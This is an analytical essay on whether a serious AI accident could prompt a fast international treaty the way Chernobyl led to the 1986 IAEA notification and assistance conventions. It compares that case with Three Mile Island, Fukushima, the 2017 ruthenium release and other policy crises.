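# Would an AI disaster lead to a quick international treaty, as Chernobyl did?

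## How Chernobyl led to two treaties in five months

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. Five months later, on 26 September, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention) obliges states to report accidents that may affect other countries. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency (Assistance Convention) sets rules for requesting and giving help after an accident.

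States often take years to agree on a treaty. Because these two came so quickly, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect that a bad enough AI accident would push governments into agreement in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, is the most prominent person to make the comparison. In February 2026 he told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could jolt world leaders into acting. He was partly repeating what the head of an AI company had told him in private, that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate.

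Russell told the story again that summer, on a podcast with Nils Gilman. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* that the executive did not expect governments to intervene until such a disaster happened, and feared a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later if they still did not. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman gives the examples Russell had in mind: hackers' tools cutting off a whole country's electricity or paralysing its financial system for weeks, or an engineered pathogen. Russell put Chernobyl's toll at around four thousand lives and roughly a trillion dollars in today's terms.

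A private remark by an unnamed person shows that someone in the industry thinks this way, but it is weak evidence of anything more. The remark is also about regulation, which a government can impose on companies in its own territory without asking any other government. Gilman mentions a case in which a government acted without a disaster. The US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because of the cyberattack abilities it had shown in testing, and lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later.

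The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, describes the argument that an AI disaster could lead to a treaty between states, though it doesn't fully endorse it. According to this argument, the dangers of advanced AI seem too abstract to most policymakers, so it would take a warning shot to move them, meaning an event that makes a larger future danger credible without being the full catastrophe. People who make this argument usually cite Chernobyl, which led to binding treaties within months, as proof that this can happen.

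How far the Chernobyl precedent applies to AI depends on what made the 1986 response quick. Five features of the accident may explain it. The harm crossed borders. It was visible, in that instruments in another country detected it two days after the explosion. Other governments could establish what had caused it and who was answerable (attribution). A state was responsible, because the plant belonged to the Soviet government. And the Soviet government and its critics already belonged to the same institution. The Option Space, which compared Chernobyl with cases such as the ozone hole and COVID-19, arrived at an overlapping list that also includes aligned political interests and a ready solution.

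"A treaty in five months" can mean several things. A binding agreement creates legal duties for the states that consent to it, while declarations, codes and action plans create none, even if governments endorse them. A conference that adopts a treaty only settles its wording. States then consent, usually by signing and later ratifying, which means confirming the signature after completing their own constitutional procedure, often a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once the number of states set in its text have consented, and from then on it binds only states that have consented.

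Voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents already existed in 1986, so Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, had to explain to reporters what a treaty would have changed in April. He told them "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" (Los Angeles Times, *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents*).

### From the explosion to entry into force

On 28 April, two days after the explosion at Chernobyl, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after Swedish pressure, according to The Option Space, and even then played down its severity. Many Western governments were indignant at the silence, which had lasted nearly three days by the Los Angeles Times' count.

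Besides being angry, they wanted practical changes. At the beginning of May the cloud reached Belgium, 2,000 kilometres from the reactor. The Belgian delegate later told the IAEA what his government had found lacking, starting with any organised exchange of information between countries. On 7 May the Belgian foreign minister, Leo Tindemans, made a proposal to the European Community. In the same weeks Australia was pressing for two agreements, one on notification and one on emergency help. At their Tokyo summit on 5 May, the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, called for a convention that would commit states to report nuclear accidents. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed in a speech an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power.

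The dates that follow come from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), a file that the agency's executive body, the Board of Governors, sent to member states. On 21 May, twenty-five days after the explosion, the Board decided to convene government experts to draft both agreements. On 13 June it asked for a special session of the General Conference, in which all members sit, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Agenda* (1986). Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. The states included the United States, the Soviet Union, China, both Germanys, and Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the meeting, and three working groups did the drafting.

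Soviet officials did not disclose the full extent of the damage until a meeting with the IAEA on 25 August, after the experts had finished drafting both treaties. The experts could write them without a full account of the accident because they only needed to know which country's reactor the radioactive cloud had come from and that its government had kept quiet.

The Board commended the drafts on 22 September. The special session opened on the 24th, and on the 26th the 94 delegations present adopted both conventions by consensus. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once. The Early Notification Convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months and a day after the explosion, and the Assistance Convention on 26 February 1987. Two IAEA officials, Flakus and Johnson, later called the five months to adoption "a very short time span". Some of the negotiators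 had been surprised by their progress. The Swedish expert said in August that the meeting had achieved more than anyone could have expected.

### Why it went so fast

Much of the substance of the two treaties existed before the accident. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a short history in the IAEA's own *Bulletin* for 1987, traces the idea to 1959, when the agency first planned how to arrange help after radiation accidents. Four Nordic states signed an assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963, and in 1967 the agency circulated model agreements that other neighbouring states could copy.

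The most important work began in 1982. In February, the IAEA's Board asked the director general to convene a group of experts, open to all member states, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984). That group met in June, another group prepared a text in April 1983, and the IAEA published it in January 1984. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered what a state should report when radioactive material crosses a border.

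Neither document was binding. The IAEA offered the 1984 text as a recommendation for states that wanted to negotiate bilateral or regional agreements, and left them free to agree on other terms. But the two sets of guidelines covered the same subjects as the two conventions. The IAEA's secretariat prepared draft treaties for the July meeting, and the Australian expert called those drafts invaluable. According to the Los Angeles Times, the reporting guidelines were the basis of the Early Notification Convention. Soviet officials had helped to write those guidelines, so the Soviet Union, which had the most reason to resist a reporting duty, had already worked through the subject before Chernobyl, when less was at stake.

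The earlier history also allows a rough test of how much the accident contributed. At the final expert meeting, the American delegate recalled that his government had put forward a proposal in 1981, and that until the last few months the international community "had not been ready" to adopt such conventions. The forum and the subject were the same in 1986 as in 1981, but Chernobyl had happened in between. This is unusually strong evidence for diplomatic history that an accident can turn a stalled idea into law, although Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 brought no comparable treaties. It is equally strong evidence that the idea has to exist already, since the experts had four weeks and spent most of their argument on one article.

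Having a forum already in place also saved time. The Board was a standing body that could call a meeting within weeks, and van Gorkom, like two of his three vice-chairmen, was already his country's resident representative in Vienna. The Option Space argues that the treaties would have taken years without the IAEA, because neither Cold War bloc would have trusted a conference convened by the other, and few bodies had both nuclear expertise and experience in drafting treaties. This is a guess, and the slow treaties the paper cites for comparison, such as the law of the sea, which took nine years to negotiate, were much larger undertakings, as the paper concedes. Its closest comparison is probably the Mine Ban Treaty, which took 14 months by an improvised fast track. That would suggest a delay of about a year, which is still long enough for public anger to fade.

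Governments that relied on nuclear power also wanted a treaty quickly, to protect the technology. About 390 nuclear power plants were operating in the world, and these governments feared losing public consent. One delegate told the IAEA session that Chernobyl had dealt "a near-fatal blow" to nuclear energy and that the industry's future was at stake. The Italian expert said his government would find it difficult to go on developing nuclear power without public support, and his Indonesian colleague hoped the conventions would restore confidence. Blix reported that there was "no mood of dismantling nuclear power" among the agency's 113 members. Governments without reactors wanted warnings of accidents, so both groups could sign the same text.

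#### The Soviet motives

The Soviet Union had caused the harm, so its consent was the most necessary and the hardest to explain. Gorbachev had spoken on 14 May, a week before the Board's decision, and the Soviet expert later presented the conventions as the first steps towards the regime Gorbachev had suggested. Signing could therefore look like carrying out a Soviet proposal rather than giving in to critics. The Option Space also cites glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, as a reason for Soviet consent.

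Money was probably another reason the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty on future warnings. West European governments estimated their losses, mainly from contaminated food, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviet Union refused to discuss compensation, arguing that the food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for determining liability. The treaty did not require it to change that position, and was consistent with its official explanation for the delay in reporting the accident in April. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the Soviet delegation, maintained that the government had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border. Since the government said it would have reported the accident had it known this, it gave up little by promising to report future ones.

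This account relies on public statements by people who had reason to look co-operative, and the private deliberations in Moscow may have been different. Still, the agreement required little of the Soviet Union and gave it a way to move past the accusations against it.

#### The quarrel over nuclear weapons

One dispute nearly prevented agreement on the Early Notification Convention. Most delegations wanted it to cover every nuclear accident, including accidents with nuclear weapons, and Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed a text that would do so. According to the Iranian expert, two countries blocked it. The Australian expert said that three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favoured the widest coverage from the start. France had co-sponsored the proposal, and China and Britain both spoke for reporting weapons accidents, so the two countries that blocked it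 were the United States and, it seems, the Soviet Union. The American expert said that until the second-to-last day his instructions had been to oppose any inclusion of weapons activities, "whether implicit or explicit", for reasons of national security.

On 15 August, the final day, the chairman proposed adding a sentence saying that states "may notify" other nuclear accidents. Washington authorised its expert to accept it. He explained that the world's public urgently wanted the conventions and that refusing to compromise would be irresponsible. The other side also gave way. The Spanish expert, who had repeatedly declared that his country would stay out unless its proposals were accepted, joined the consensus. The Indian expert called the recommendations "faint-hearted" and the drafts "flawed by congenital defects", but did not obstruct them. Only the Italian expert refused to join the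 consensus on scope, and he merely reserved his government's position until September. In August 1987, Watanabe listed Italy, Spain, India and Iran among the signatories.

Time pressure favoured the narrowest text. The public was watching, and a delegation that held out for more risked being blamed if the talks produced no treaty. Delegates on both sides of the argument mentioned the public in their closing statements.

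#### Three consents

The final clauses shortened the time between adoption and entry into force. Under article 12, the Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three states and would take effect thirty days after the third consented. A state could consent by signature alone, without ratification, if its constitution allowed. At least three states must have done so on or near the day of adoption, since the press reported on 26 September that the convention would take effect on 27 October.

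Other IAEA treaties had taken longer to enter into force. Watanabe notes that the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, adopted in 1979, entered into force only in February 1987, and that the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage, adopted in 1963, did so in 1977. The Argentine expert called the low threshold for entry into force set in 1986 "a worrying indication of the interests which lay behind the convention".

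He had a point, because a treaty in force among three states binds very few countries. The United States still needed the Senate's consent to both conventions. Article 13 of the Early Notification Convention allows a state to declare that it will apply the convention provisionally before it is bound. At the September session, representatives of most countries with operating nuclear power plants also said that they would observe the convention voluntarily until it took effect. In practice, the rule began to work on the day of adoption because countries had promised to follow it, while the legal duty spread more slowly. Today the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, four of them international organisations.

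States could also join without accepting every provision. Both treaties let a government opt out of compulsory arbitration and of the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the Assistance Convention also lets it opt out of the rules on immunities and on claims. Indonesia announced in August that it would opt out of the dispute provisions if it joined, and France reserved the right to make declarations under all of the opt-out clauses. Without these clauses, both countries might have taken longer to decide.

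### What the conventions oblige states to do

The Early Notification Convention has seventeen short articles. The summary below follows the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The duties apply when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" for another state. The article covers reactors, fuel plants, waste, transport and a few other civil uses, whether the state runs them or someone under its jurisdiction or control does. |
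| 2 | The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the accident affects or may affect, and then promptly send them information that helps to limit the harm. |
| 3 | States may report other nuclear accidents. |
| 4 | The IAEA passes the notice on to parties, to its other members and to any other state at risk. |
| 5 | The information includes the time, place and cause of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and the protective measures taken. The state may give it in confidence. |
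| 6 | The state answers requests for more information as far as is reasonably practicable. |
| 7 | Each state names an authority and a contact point, available at all hours. |
| 8 | On request, the IAEA studies a radiation monitoring system for a party without nuclear activities that borders on a nuclear state outside the convention. |
| 9–10 | States may make further arrangements with each other, and existing agreements stand. |
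| 11 | States settle disputes by negotiation and, if that fails within a year, by arbitration or in the International Court of Justice, unless they have opted out. |
| 12–17 | The final clauses include the three-consent rule, provisional application, and withdrawal on one year's notice. |

Article 2 of the notification convention contains the central duty to warn other states, but the last phrase of article 1 weakens it. A state owes a warning only if the release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, a term the text does not define. The state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the release meets this condition. The Dutch expert pointed this out on the last day of drafting, and noted that the same state also judges how likely the release is to reach a neighbour. Switzerland, with Austria and Italy, had wanted a simpler rule, under which any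 government that took emergency measures to protect its own population would have to tell other states. The duty to warn would then have depended on a fact anyone could check rather than on a judgement about physics. Some experts objected that the Board's mandate covered only accidents with possible effects abroad, and the proposal failed. The Swiss expert added that European countries had applied the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, so they would also interpret "significance" differently.

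It is unclear whether the convention would have required a prompt Soviet warning in April 1986. Soviet officials said that they had not realised contamination would leave the country. If that was true, article 2 would have required a warning only once they realised it. If it was false, the convention would at least have made their silence illegal. On this reading, Blix's distinction between a guideline and an obligation is correct but fairly modest.

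The Assistance Convention resembles a service contract, as the Argentine expert complained. Any party may ask any other party, or the IAEA, for help after a nuclear accident, whether or not the accident began on its own territory (article 2). The state that receives the request must "promptly decide and notify" whether it can help, and the scope and terms of that help, but it has no duty to help. The firm duties are preparatory. Parties must tell the IAEA in advance, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could make available, and they must name contact points (article 4).

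Most of the remaining articles protect the helper. The requesting state directs the operation on its own territory (article 3) but must return equipment. It repays costs if the help was not free, though under article 7 the helper should consider the needs of developing countries before asking for repayment. Foreign personnel are immune from arrest and legal process and exempt from tax (article 8). Under article 10 the requesting state may not sue the helpers for damage they cause. It handles third-party claims in their place and compensates them for their own losses, except in cases of wilful misconduct. The US expert said his government would find it easier to offer help to states that accepted these clauses in full.

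The Luxembourg expert pointed out that this would let a state that had caused an accident send help to a neighbour suffering from the fallout and then charge the neighbour for it. He doubted that his government would sign. Watanabe's list of August 1987 includes Luxembourg under the Early Notification Convention but not under the Assistance Convention.

### What the conventions left out

The duty to notify did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. At the September session, all five nuclear-weapon states gave a pledge to report weapons accidents whose effects seemed likely to reach a neighbouring country. The Japanese expert hoped that states would treat article 3 "as a genuine legal obligation", but it says only that they "may" report these accidents, and states can abandon a pledge without breaking the law. The French expert declared that even under the convention, a state implicitly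 kept the right to withhold information if disclosure endangered its national security.

The duty to report also covered less than the voluntary guidelines it was based on. The Argentine expert said the drafters had left out some of the 1985 recommendations, and he singled out the chapters on which events to report and on joint emergency planning. He also regretted the loss of an article that would have required affected states to send their own radiation measurements to the IAEA, so that others could follow the radioactive cloud. Iran proposed merely mentioning advance planning among the subjects on which neighbours might make agreements. Only the American delegation objected, but the words were dropped. In September the Netherlands asked that states voluntarily report every accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. The conference referred this and similar proposals to the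 Board for later discussion.

Neither convention has any rule about how to build or run a reactor. The Belgian delegate had named common safety criteria as one of the needs that Chernobyl exposed, and Blix said after the session that the agency would consider mandatory minimum standards. He could immediately announce an increase in the safety budget from 6 to 8 million dollars a year and more of the voluntary inspections that the IAEA carries out at the invitation of governments. These inspections would rise from three a year to about 12 in 1987 and 20 a year by 1988.

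The drafters also left out liability, the question of who pays for damage abroad. Two older treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, place liability on the operator of the plant, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither. In the summer of 1986 West Germany could not get agreement even to mention in the preambles that every state must ensure that its nuclear activities do not endanger health and the environment. The Australian expert regretted, in careful language, that the texts did not refer to the principle, which governments had accepted at Stockholm in 1972, that a state must prevent activities under its control from damaging the environment of others.

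Agreements on liability and safety took longer. In March 1987 the IAEA's committee on liability settled for linking the two existing liability treaties, and left a global convention on the liability of states as a longer-term possibility. States adopted the Joint Protocol linking the two treaties in September 1988, nearly two and a half years after the accident, and it entered into force in 1992. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and entered into force in 1996. Under it, states accept general safety duties for civil nuclear power plants and review each other's reports.

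## Nuclear accidents that produced no quick treaty

The nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 did not lead governments to adopt a treaty. Neither did a much less famous event, the cloud of radioactive ruthenium that laboratories measured across Europe in autumn 2017. The IAEA existed in all three years, and the United States, Japan and Russia were members. Comparing these cases with Chernobyl should therefore give some idea of what, besides having a forum, made the difference in 1986.

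### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania malfunctioned, and further mechanical failures and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown. Very little radioactive material escaped and nobody died as an immediate result, but the public was extremely alarmed. Officials contradicted each other, and about 140,000 people left the area voluntarily. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out twelve days earlier. Fischer, in *L'AIEA : vision & réalité*, an essay on the IAEA's history, writes that the two-billion-dollar plant was beyond repair and that orders for new American reactors stopped abruptly.

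Foreign governments paid close attention. According to The Option Space, the US State Department sent Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports to many countries, including Ireland and Venezuela, which were considering nuclear power. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and anti-nuclear protesters demonstrated in Germany. Regulators outside the United States changed their emergency planning and operator training. But governments mostly gathered information and reviewed their own policies, and did not press for an agreement.

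Most of the reform took place in the United States. President Carter set up a commission under John Kemeny, and its report led the regulator to overhaul operator training, emergency planning and the design of equipment for its users. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO sets operating standards, inspects its members' plants and compares their results, so the managers of a badly run plant have to answer to their peers. The IAEA secretariat reassessed the agency's safety codes, which remained voluntary. In 1982 it also launched the Operational Safety Review Team missions, in which international experts examine a plant at its government's invitation. Blix expanded these voluntary inspections after Chernobyl.

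The Option Space attributes the lack of a treaty to the kind of failure Three Mile Island exposed. The faults were in American regulation, which the United States could correct alone, whereas Chernobyl showed that no state had a duty to warn its neighbours. This explanation is only half convincing, because no such duty existed in 1979 either. IAEA officials noticed the gap and re-examined the agency's emergency arrangements after Three Mile Island, and the guidelines behind the 1986 conventions followed. The US government made its own proposal in 1981. But no country had yet suffered from the lack of such a duty.

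### Fukushima and the amendment that failed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people had to leave nearby towns, and the accident contaminated water, food and air. Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated 7, the highest level on the IAEA's scale for nuclear accidents. Nobody disputed where the radioactive material had come from, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience than in 1986. Yet The Option Space notes that the accident produced only a non-binding Action Plan.

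By 2011, the duty to warn that had been missing in 1986 was in force, as were rules on assistance and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The convention had 77 parties by the time of the dispute described below, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015). But it sets no precise standard that a reactor must meet.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with the design and construction of plants. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) on the conference that considered the proposal, it said plants "shall be designed and constructed" with the objective of preventing accidents and limiting their effects. The Swiss government argued that stricter standards could help avoid another Fukushima. Switzerland had decided after that accident to move away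 from nuclear power, so it had less to lose from strict rules than countries that planned to keep building reactors.

In April 2014 the parties agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. An informal working group met eight times between June 2014 and February 2015, according to the German Environment Ministry, which sent experts to push for the change. The amendment needed a two-thirds majority.

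Diplomats told Reuters that Russia and the United States opposed the amendment (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*, 2015). Opponents argued that it would get stuck in lengthy parliamentary ratification. One European diplomat gave a more basic objection, saying that for the countries against the proposal it was "a matter of national sovereignty" (elEconomista, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). Meanwhile, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, was reporting concrete safety improvements at every plant he had visited since the accident. Governments that preferred to act nationally could cite these as evidence that the amendment was unnecessary.

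The worry about ratification was reasonable but probably not decisive. An amendment has to follow the procedure of the treaty it changes, which leaves less room for the methods that brought the 1986 conventions into force quickly. Still, governments that wanted the Swiss rule could have adopted it and accepted a slow entry into force, as they had with other nuclear treaties. The sovereignty objection would have applied even if parliaments had voted quickly.

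The objection was also old. In the early 1990s the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, reviewed what governments had done since Chernobyl and found that some states wanted to make compliance with international safety standards mandatory. Others, including the United States, believed that this would infringe national sovereignty and that each nation was responsible for its own reactors. The United States kept this position after Chernobyl, and still held it in 2015, after Fukushima.

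Seventy-two countries met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, almost four years after the accident. World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reports that the amendment failed to gain consensus and the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (2015), the head of the Russian delegation welcomed the commitment to consensus. Because the conference worked by consensus, the text could contain only what Russia and the United States would accept.

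The Declaration has some value because it contains principles taken from the Swiss proposal, and the parties agreed to report at the convention's peer review meetings on how they apply them. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, the director of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called the result a success for his country. But the commitment is political, so a government that ignores the principles can expect awkward questions from the other parties and no legal consequences.

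### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told the Ring of Five, an informal network of laboratories in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air over Milan. Ruthenium-106 is a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel and does not occur naturally. Later that day, laboratories in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway reported ruthenium too. Within two days, radiation authorities in several countries had published notices.

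The main scientific account is *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, by Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019). They collected more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout from some 330 places. The highest reading was 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September. A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, so in a cubic metre of that air one ruthenium atom decayed about every six seconds. This was harmless, but more than ten thousand times the lowest level the laboratories' instruments can detect.

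The concentrations were harmless, but across a continent they added up to a large release, which Masson and colleagues estimated at about 250 trillion becquerels of ruthenium-106. An explosion at the Tomsk-7 reprocessing plant in Siberia in 1993 released about half a trillion becquerels of it, and Chernobyl released less than 73,000 trillion.

#### How the scientists traced it

The researchers settled on the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, in which a plant dissolves used fuel to recover uranium and plutonium, mostly by eliminating other sources. A damaged reactor would have released many radioactive substances, but the filters held almost nothing but ruthenium. Medical sources containing ruthenium are far too weak. Russian officials had suggested a satellite that burned up on re-entry. That would have produced concentrations that increased with altitude, but stations on high mountains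 measured less than stations in the valleys below them. Space organisations also reported no missing satellite.

Some filters also contained traces of ruthenium-103, half of which decays in 39 days, compared with about a year for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 falls at a known rate once fuel leaves a reactor, and it showed that this fuel had left only about 530 to 590 days earlier. Reprocessing plants normally wait much longer before processing fuel, at least four years at La Hague in France, because fresher fuel is too radioactive to handle easily.

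Masson and colleagues discuss one reason somebody might have hurried. An experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy needed an extremely strong source of cerium-144, which is easier to make from fresh fuel. The only supplier identified as capable of making it was Mayak, a large state-owned nuclear complex in the southern Urals, which cancelled the order shortly after the release. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and the researchers claim only that their findings don't contradict it.

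The evidence about location was stronger. More than thirty stations in Romania recorded the cloud arriving from the east and leaving within about three days. It covered the country's whole width, roughly 600 kilometres, so it must have spread over a long journey. A weather model run backwards from Zimnicea placed the air close to Mayak on 25 and 26 September. The highest fallout readings also came from within 20 kilometres of Mayak, although the researchers note that people take more measurements near nuclear sites. Only one of the eight soil samples that a French campaign group took in the area was clearly abnormal. Masson and colleagues therefore called Mayak "a likely candidate".

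Other studies agree. *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium* found that Mayak fitted the observations best of the nuclear sites in the southern Urals, with most of the release on 26 September. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) found that the stable isotopes on the filters were consistent with civilian nuclear activity. None of these studies had a sample from inside the plant, which only the Russian authorities could have provided.

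#### What became of the duty to notify

On 7 October the IAEA asked European states for their data and for any known source. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, 36 countries sent measurements. These countries, and nine others that could not take measurements, said that nothing on their territory could explain the cloud. The agency listed two Russian readings, which showed no ruthenium in Yekaterinburg and minimal levels in St Petersburg. On 21 November the Russian weather service drew attention to other readings, including one from late September at its Argayash station, near Mayak, that was 986 times the previous month's background. The head of the service denied a cover-up and said that the figures had been on its website since 13 October.

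Mayak denied being the source. Bellona (2017), an environmental organisation that follows the Russian nuclear industry, reported in December that a senior Mayak official had taken "a small step" towards admitting that the isotope could have come from the complex. Rosatom, the state corporation that runs Mayak, still denied it. Euronews (2017) reported that a French radiation expert thought Russia's denials and contradictory information made progress hard.

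Lithuania's energy minister, Žygimantas Vaičiūnas, sent the IAEA a note asking it to examine the case and ensure compliance with the Early Notification Convention, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania sends note to IAEA over radioactive leak in Russia*. He also asked the European Commission why the existing instruments did not work.

The convention did not work after the 2017 release of ruthenium-106 because it relies on the state where an accident happened to report it. The IAEA passes on such reports, and it said that it could not locate the release without one from the state concerned. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences then convened an international commission, which met in January and April 2018. *ENSREG's 2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by the European nuclear safety regulators, records that the commission reached no joint conclusion about the source.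 The regulators had asked whether measurements could be made on site, but their request "did not receive a positive answer". Russia controlled the evidence throughout, and the convention gave no one else a right to it.

Even if the accident did happen at Mayak, Russia had a second defence. The Week's *Russia refutes report that nuclear accident caused 2017 radiation cloud* (2019) quotes Rosatom's 2019 response to Masson and colleagues that there had been "no reportable events" at its plants. This was somewhat defensible under the convention's threshold of "radiological safety significance" for another state, since everyone agreed that the levels abroad were harmless. Against this, one could argue that the duty applies to releases that *may* have such effects, and that an operator who had just lost 250 trillion becquerels could hardly have known on the first day that the neighbours would be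 safe. A court or an arbitrator might have accepted that argument, but would first have had to establish that an accident took place.

The Dutch expert warned in 1986 that the state where the accident happened would be its own judge. Even after 2017, governments did not adopt a new binding rule to close this gap.

### The four accidents compared

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 | Ruthenium cloud, 2017 |
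|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm across borders | Practically none | Contaminated food and land in much of Europe | Slight; the serious harm was in Japan | None, although the cloud crossed many borders |
| Visible to other countries | Yes, through the press and US reports | Yes, on Swedish instruments after two days | Yes, at once | Only to laboratories |
| Cause and responsibility established | Yes | Yes, once the Soviet government acknowledged the accident | Yes | Scientists point to the southern Urals; Russia denies it |
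| Responsible state | Private operator under US regulation | Soviet government owned the plant | Private operator under Japanese regulation | Suspected plant is state-owned; Russia accepts no responsibility |
| Existing forum | IAEA | IAEA, with guidelines already written | IAEA, with three conventions in force | IAEA, with three conventions in force |
| Time to a binding text | None | Five months | None; a non-binding declaration after almost four years | None |

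The clearest thing in the table is that severity was not enough. Fukushima has the same rating as Chernobyl, and governments knew where and why it had happened, but they did not write a treaty. The forum cannot explain the difference either, since all four accidents had one. (This also means that the table cannot show how much a forum matters. For that, one would need a nuclear accident without an IAEA.)

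A better explanation, not among the five features, may be whether the accident exposed a missing legal rule. In 1986 no treaty with worldwide membership obliged a state to warn its neighbours. In 2011 one did, and governments that wanted to respond to Fukushima could work through existing law. If this is right, a disaster of any size leads to a treaty when it makes a gap in the law obvious.

Three Mile Island is a problem for this idea, because the same rule was missing in 1979 and no treaty followed. The obvious difference is that Chernobyl harmed other countries. Perhaps a treaty needs both a missing rule and foreign victims, or foreign victims may be enough and the missing rule only determines what the treaty says. Testing this would require an accident that did serious harm abroad when the relevant rules already existed, and there has been no such nuclear accident since 1986. The ruthenium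 cloud comes closest, but it harmed nobody.

The idea of a missing rule can also cover many cases. The Swiss government thought Fukushima had exposed one, and the events of 2017 revealed another, since no state or agency had a right to inspect the suspected site. Chernobyl itself showed that binding safety standards and a worldwide liability regime were missing, and governments spent years on both. The only missing rules they supplied within months were a duty to warn and terms for emergency help.

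Those rules probably differ from the others in how little they required of the powerful states. A promise to report future accidents requires almost nothing of a government on the day it signs. A design standard may require it to rebuild reactors or accept other countries' judgement of them, and a right of inspection lets foreigners into places like Mayak. This explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to call a rule undemanding after everyone has accepted it. But in two cases the evidence came before the outcome. The United States proposed something like the 1986 conventions in 1981, and it objected to mandatory safety standards more than twenty years before it helped to defeat the Swiss amendment. Someone who knew these positions beforehand could have predicted both results fairly well.

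### How much a few cases can show

The Option Space has made the most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI from such comparisons. Its study covers Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and briefly discusses other crises, including Fukushima. It starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when an undeniable problem, an already prepared and workable solution, and a favourable political mood coincide. Kingdon called these moments policy windows. They are short, and using them takes people who are ready to push a proposal through.

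From its cases, the study derives five conditions under which a warning shot seems more likely to lead to an international agreement:

- an established institution that can convene states and draft quickly
- clear evidence of the cause
- harm that crosses borders
- political interests that point the same way
- a technical or legal solution that is ready to use

The study's best example besides Chernobyl is the ozone layer. In 1974 scientists hypothesized that industrial chemicals were destroying the layer, and for ten years the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. In 1985 other scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a binding treaty to cut the chemicals. By then the UN Environment Programme had done preparatory work for an agreement. The American company DuPont had also developed profitable substitutes,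 so it had switched from opposing regulation to supporting it. The study concludes that the hole led to a treaty only because this work was already done. After COVID-19, whose origin remains disputed, governments negotiated for more than three years to produce a treaty, which the United States did not join.

The five conditions are plausible, and the nuclear cases above mostly fit them. But the study has weaknesses, some of which are noted in the paper. Its cases were selected because they were well documented, discrete and often mentioned in discussions of AI governance, and because their outcomes differed. The paper lists others for future work to examine, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia.

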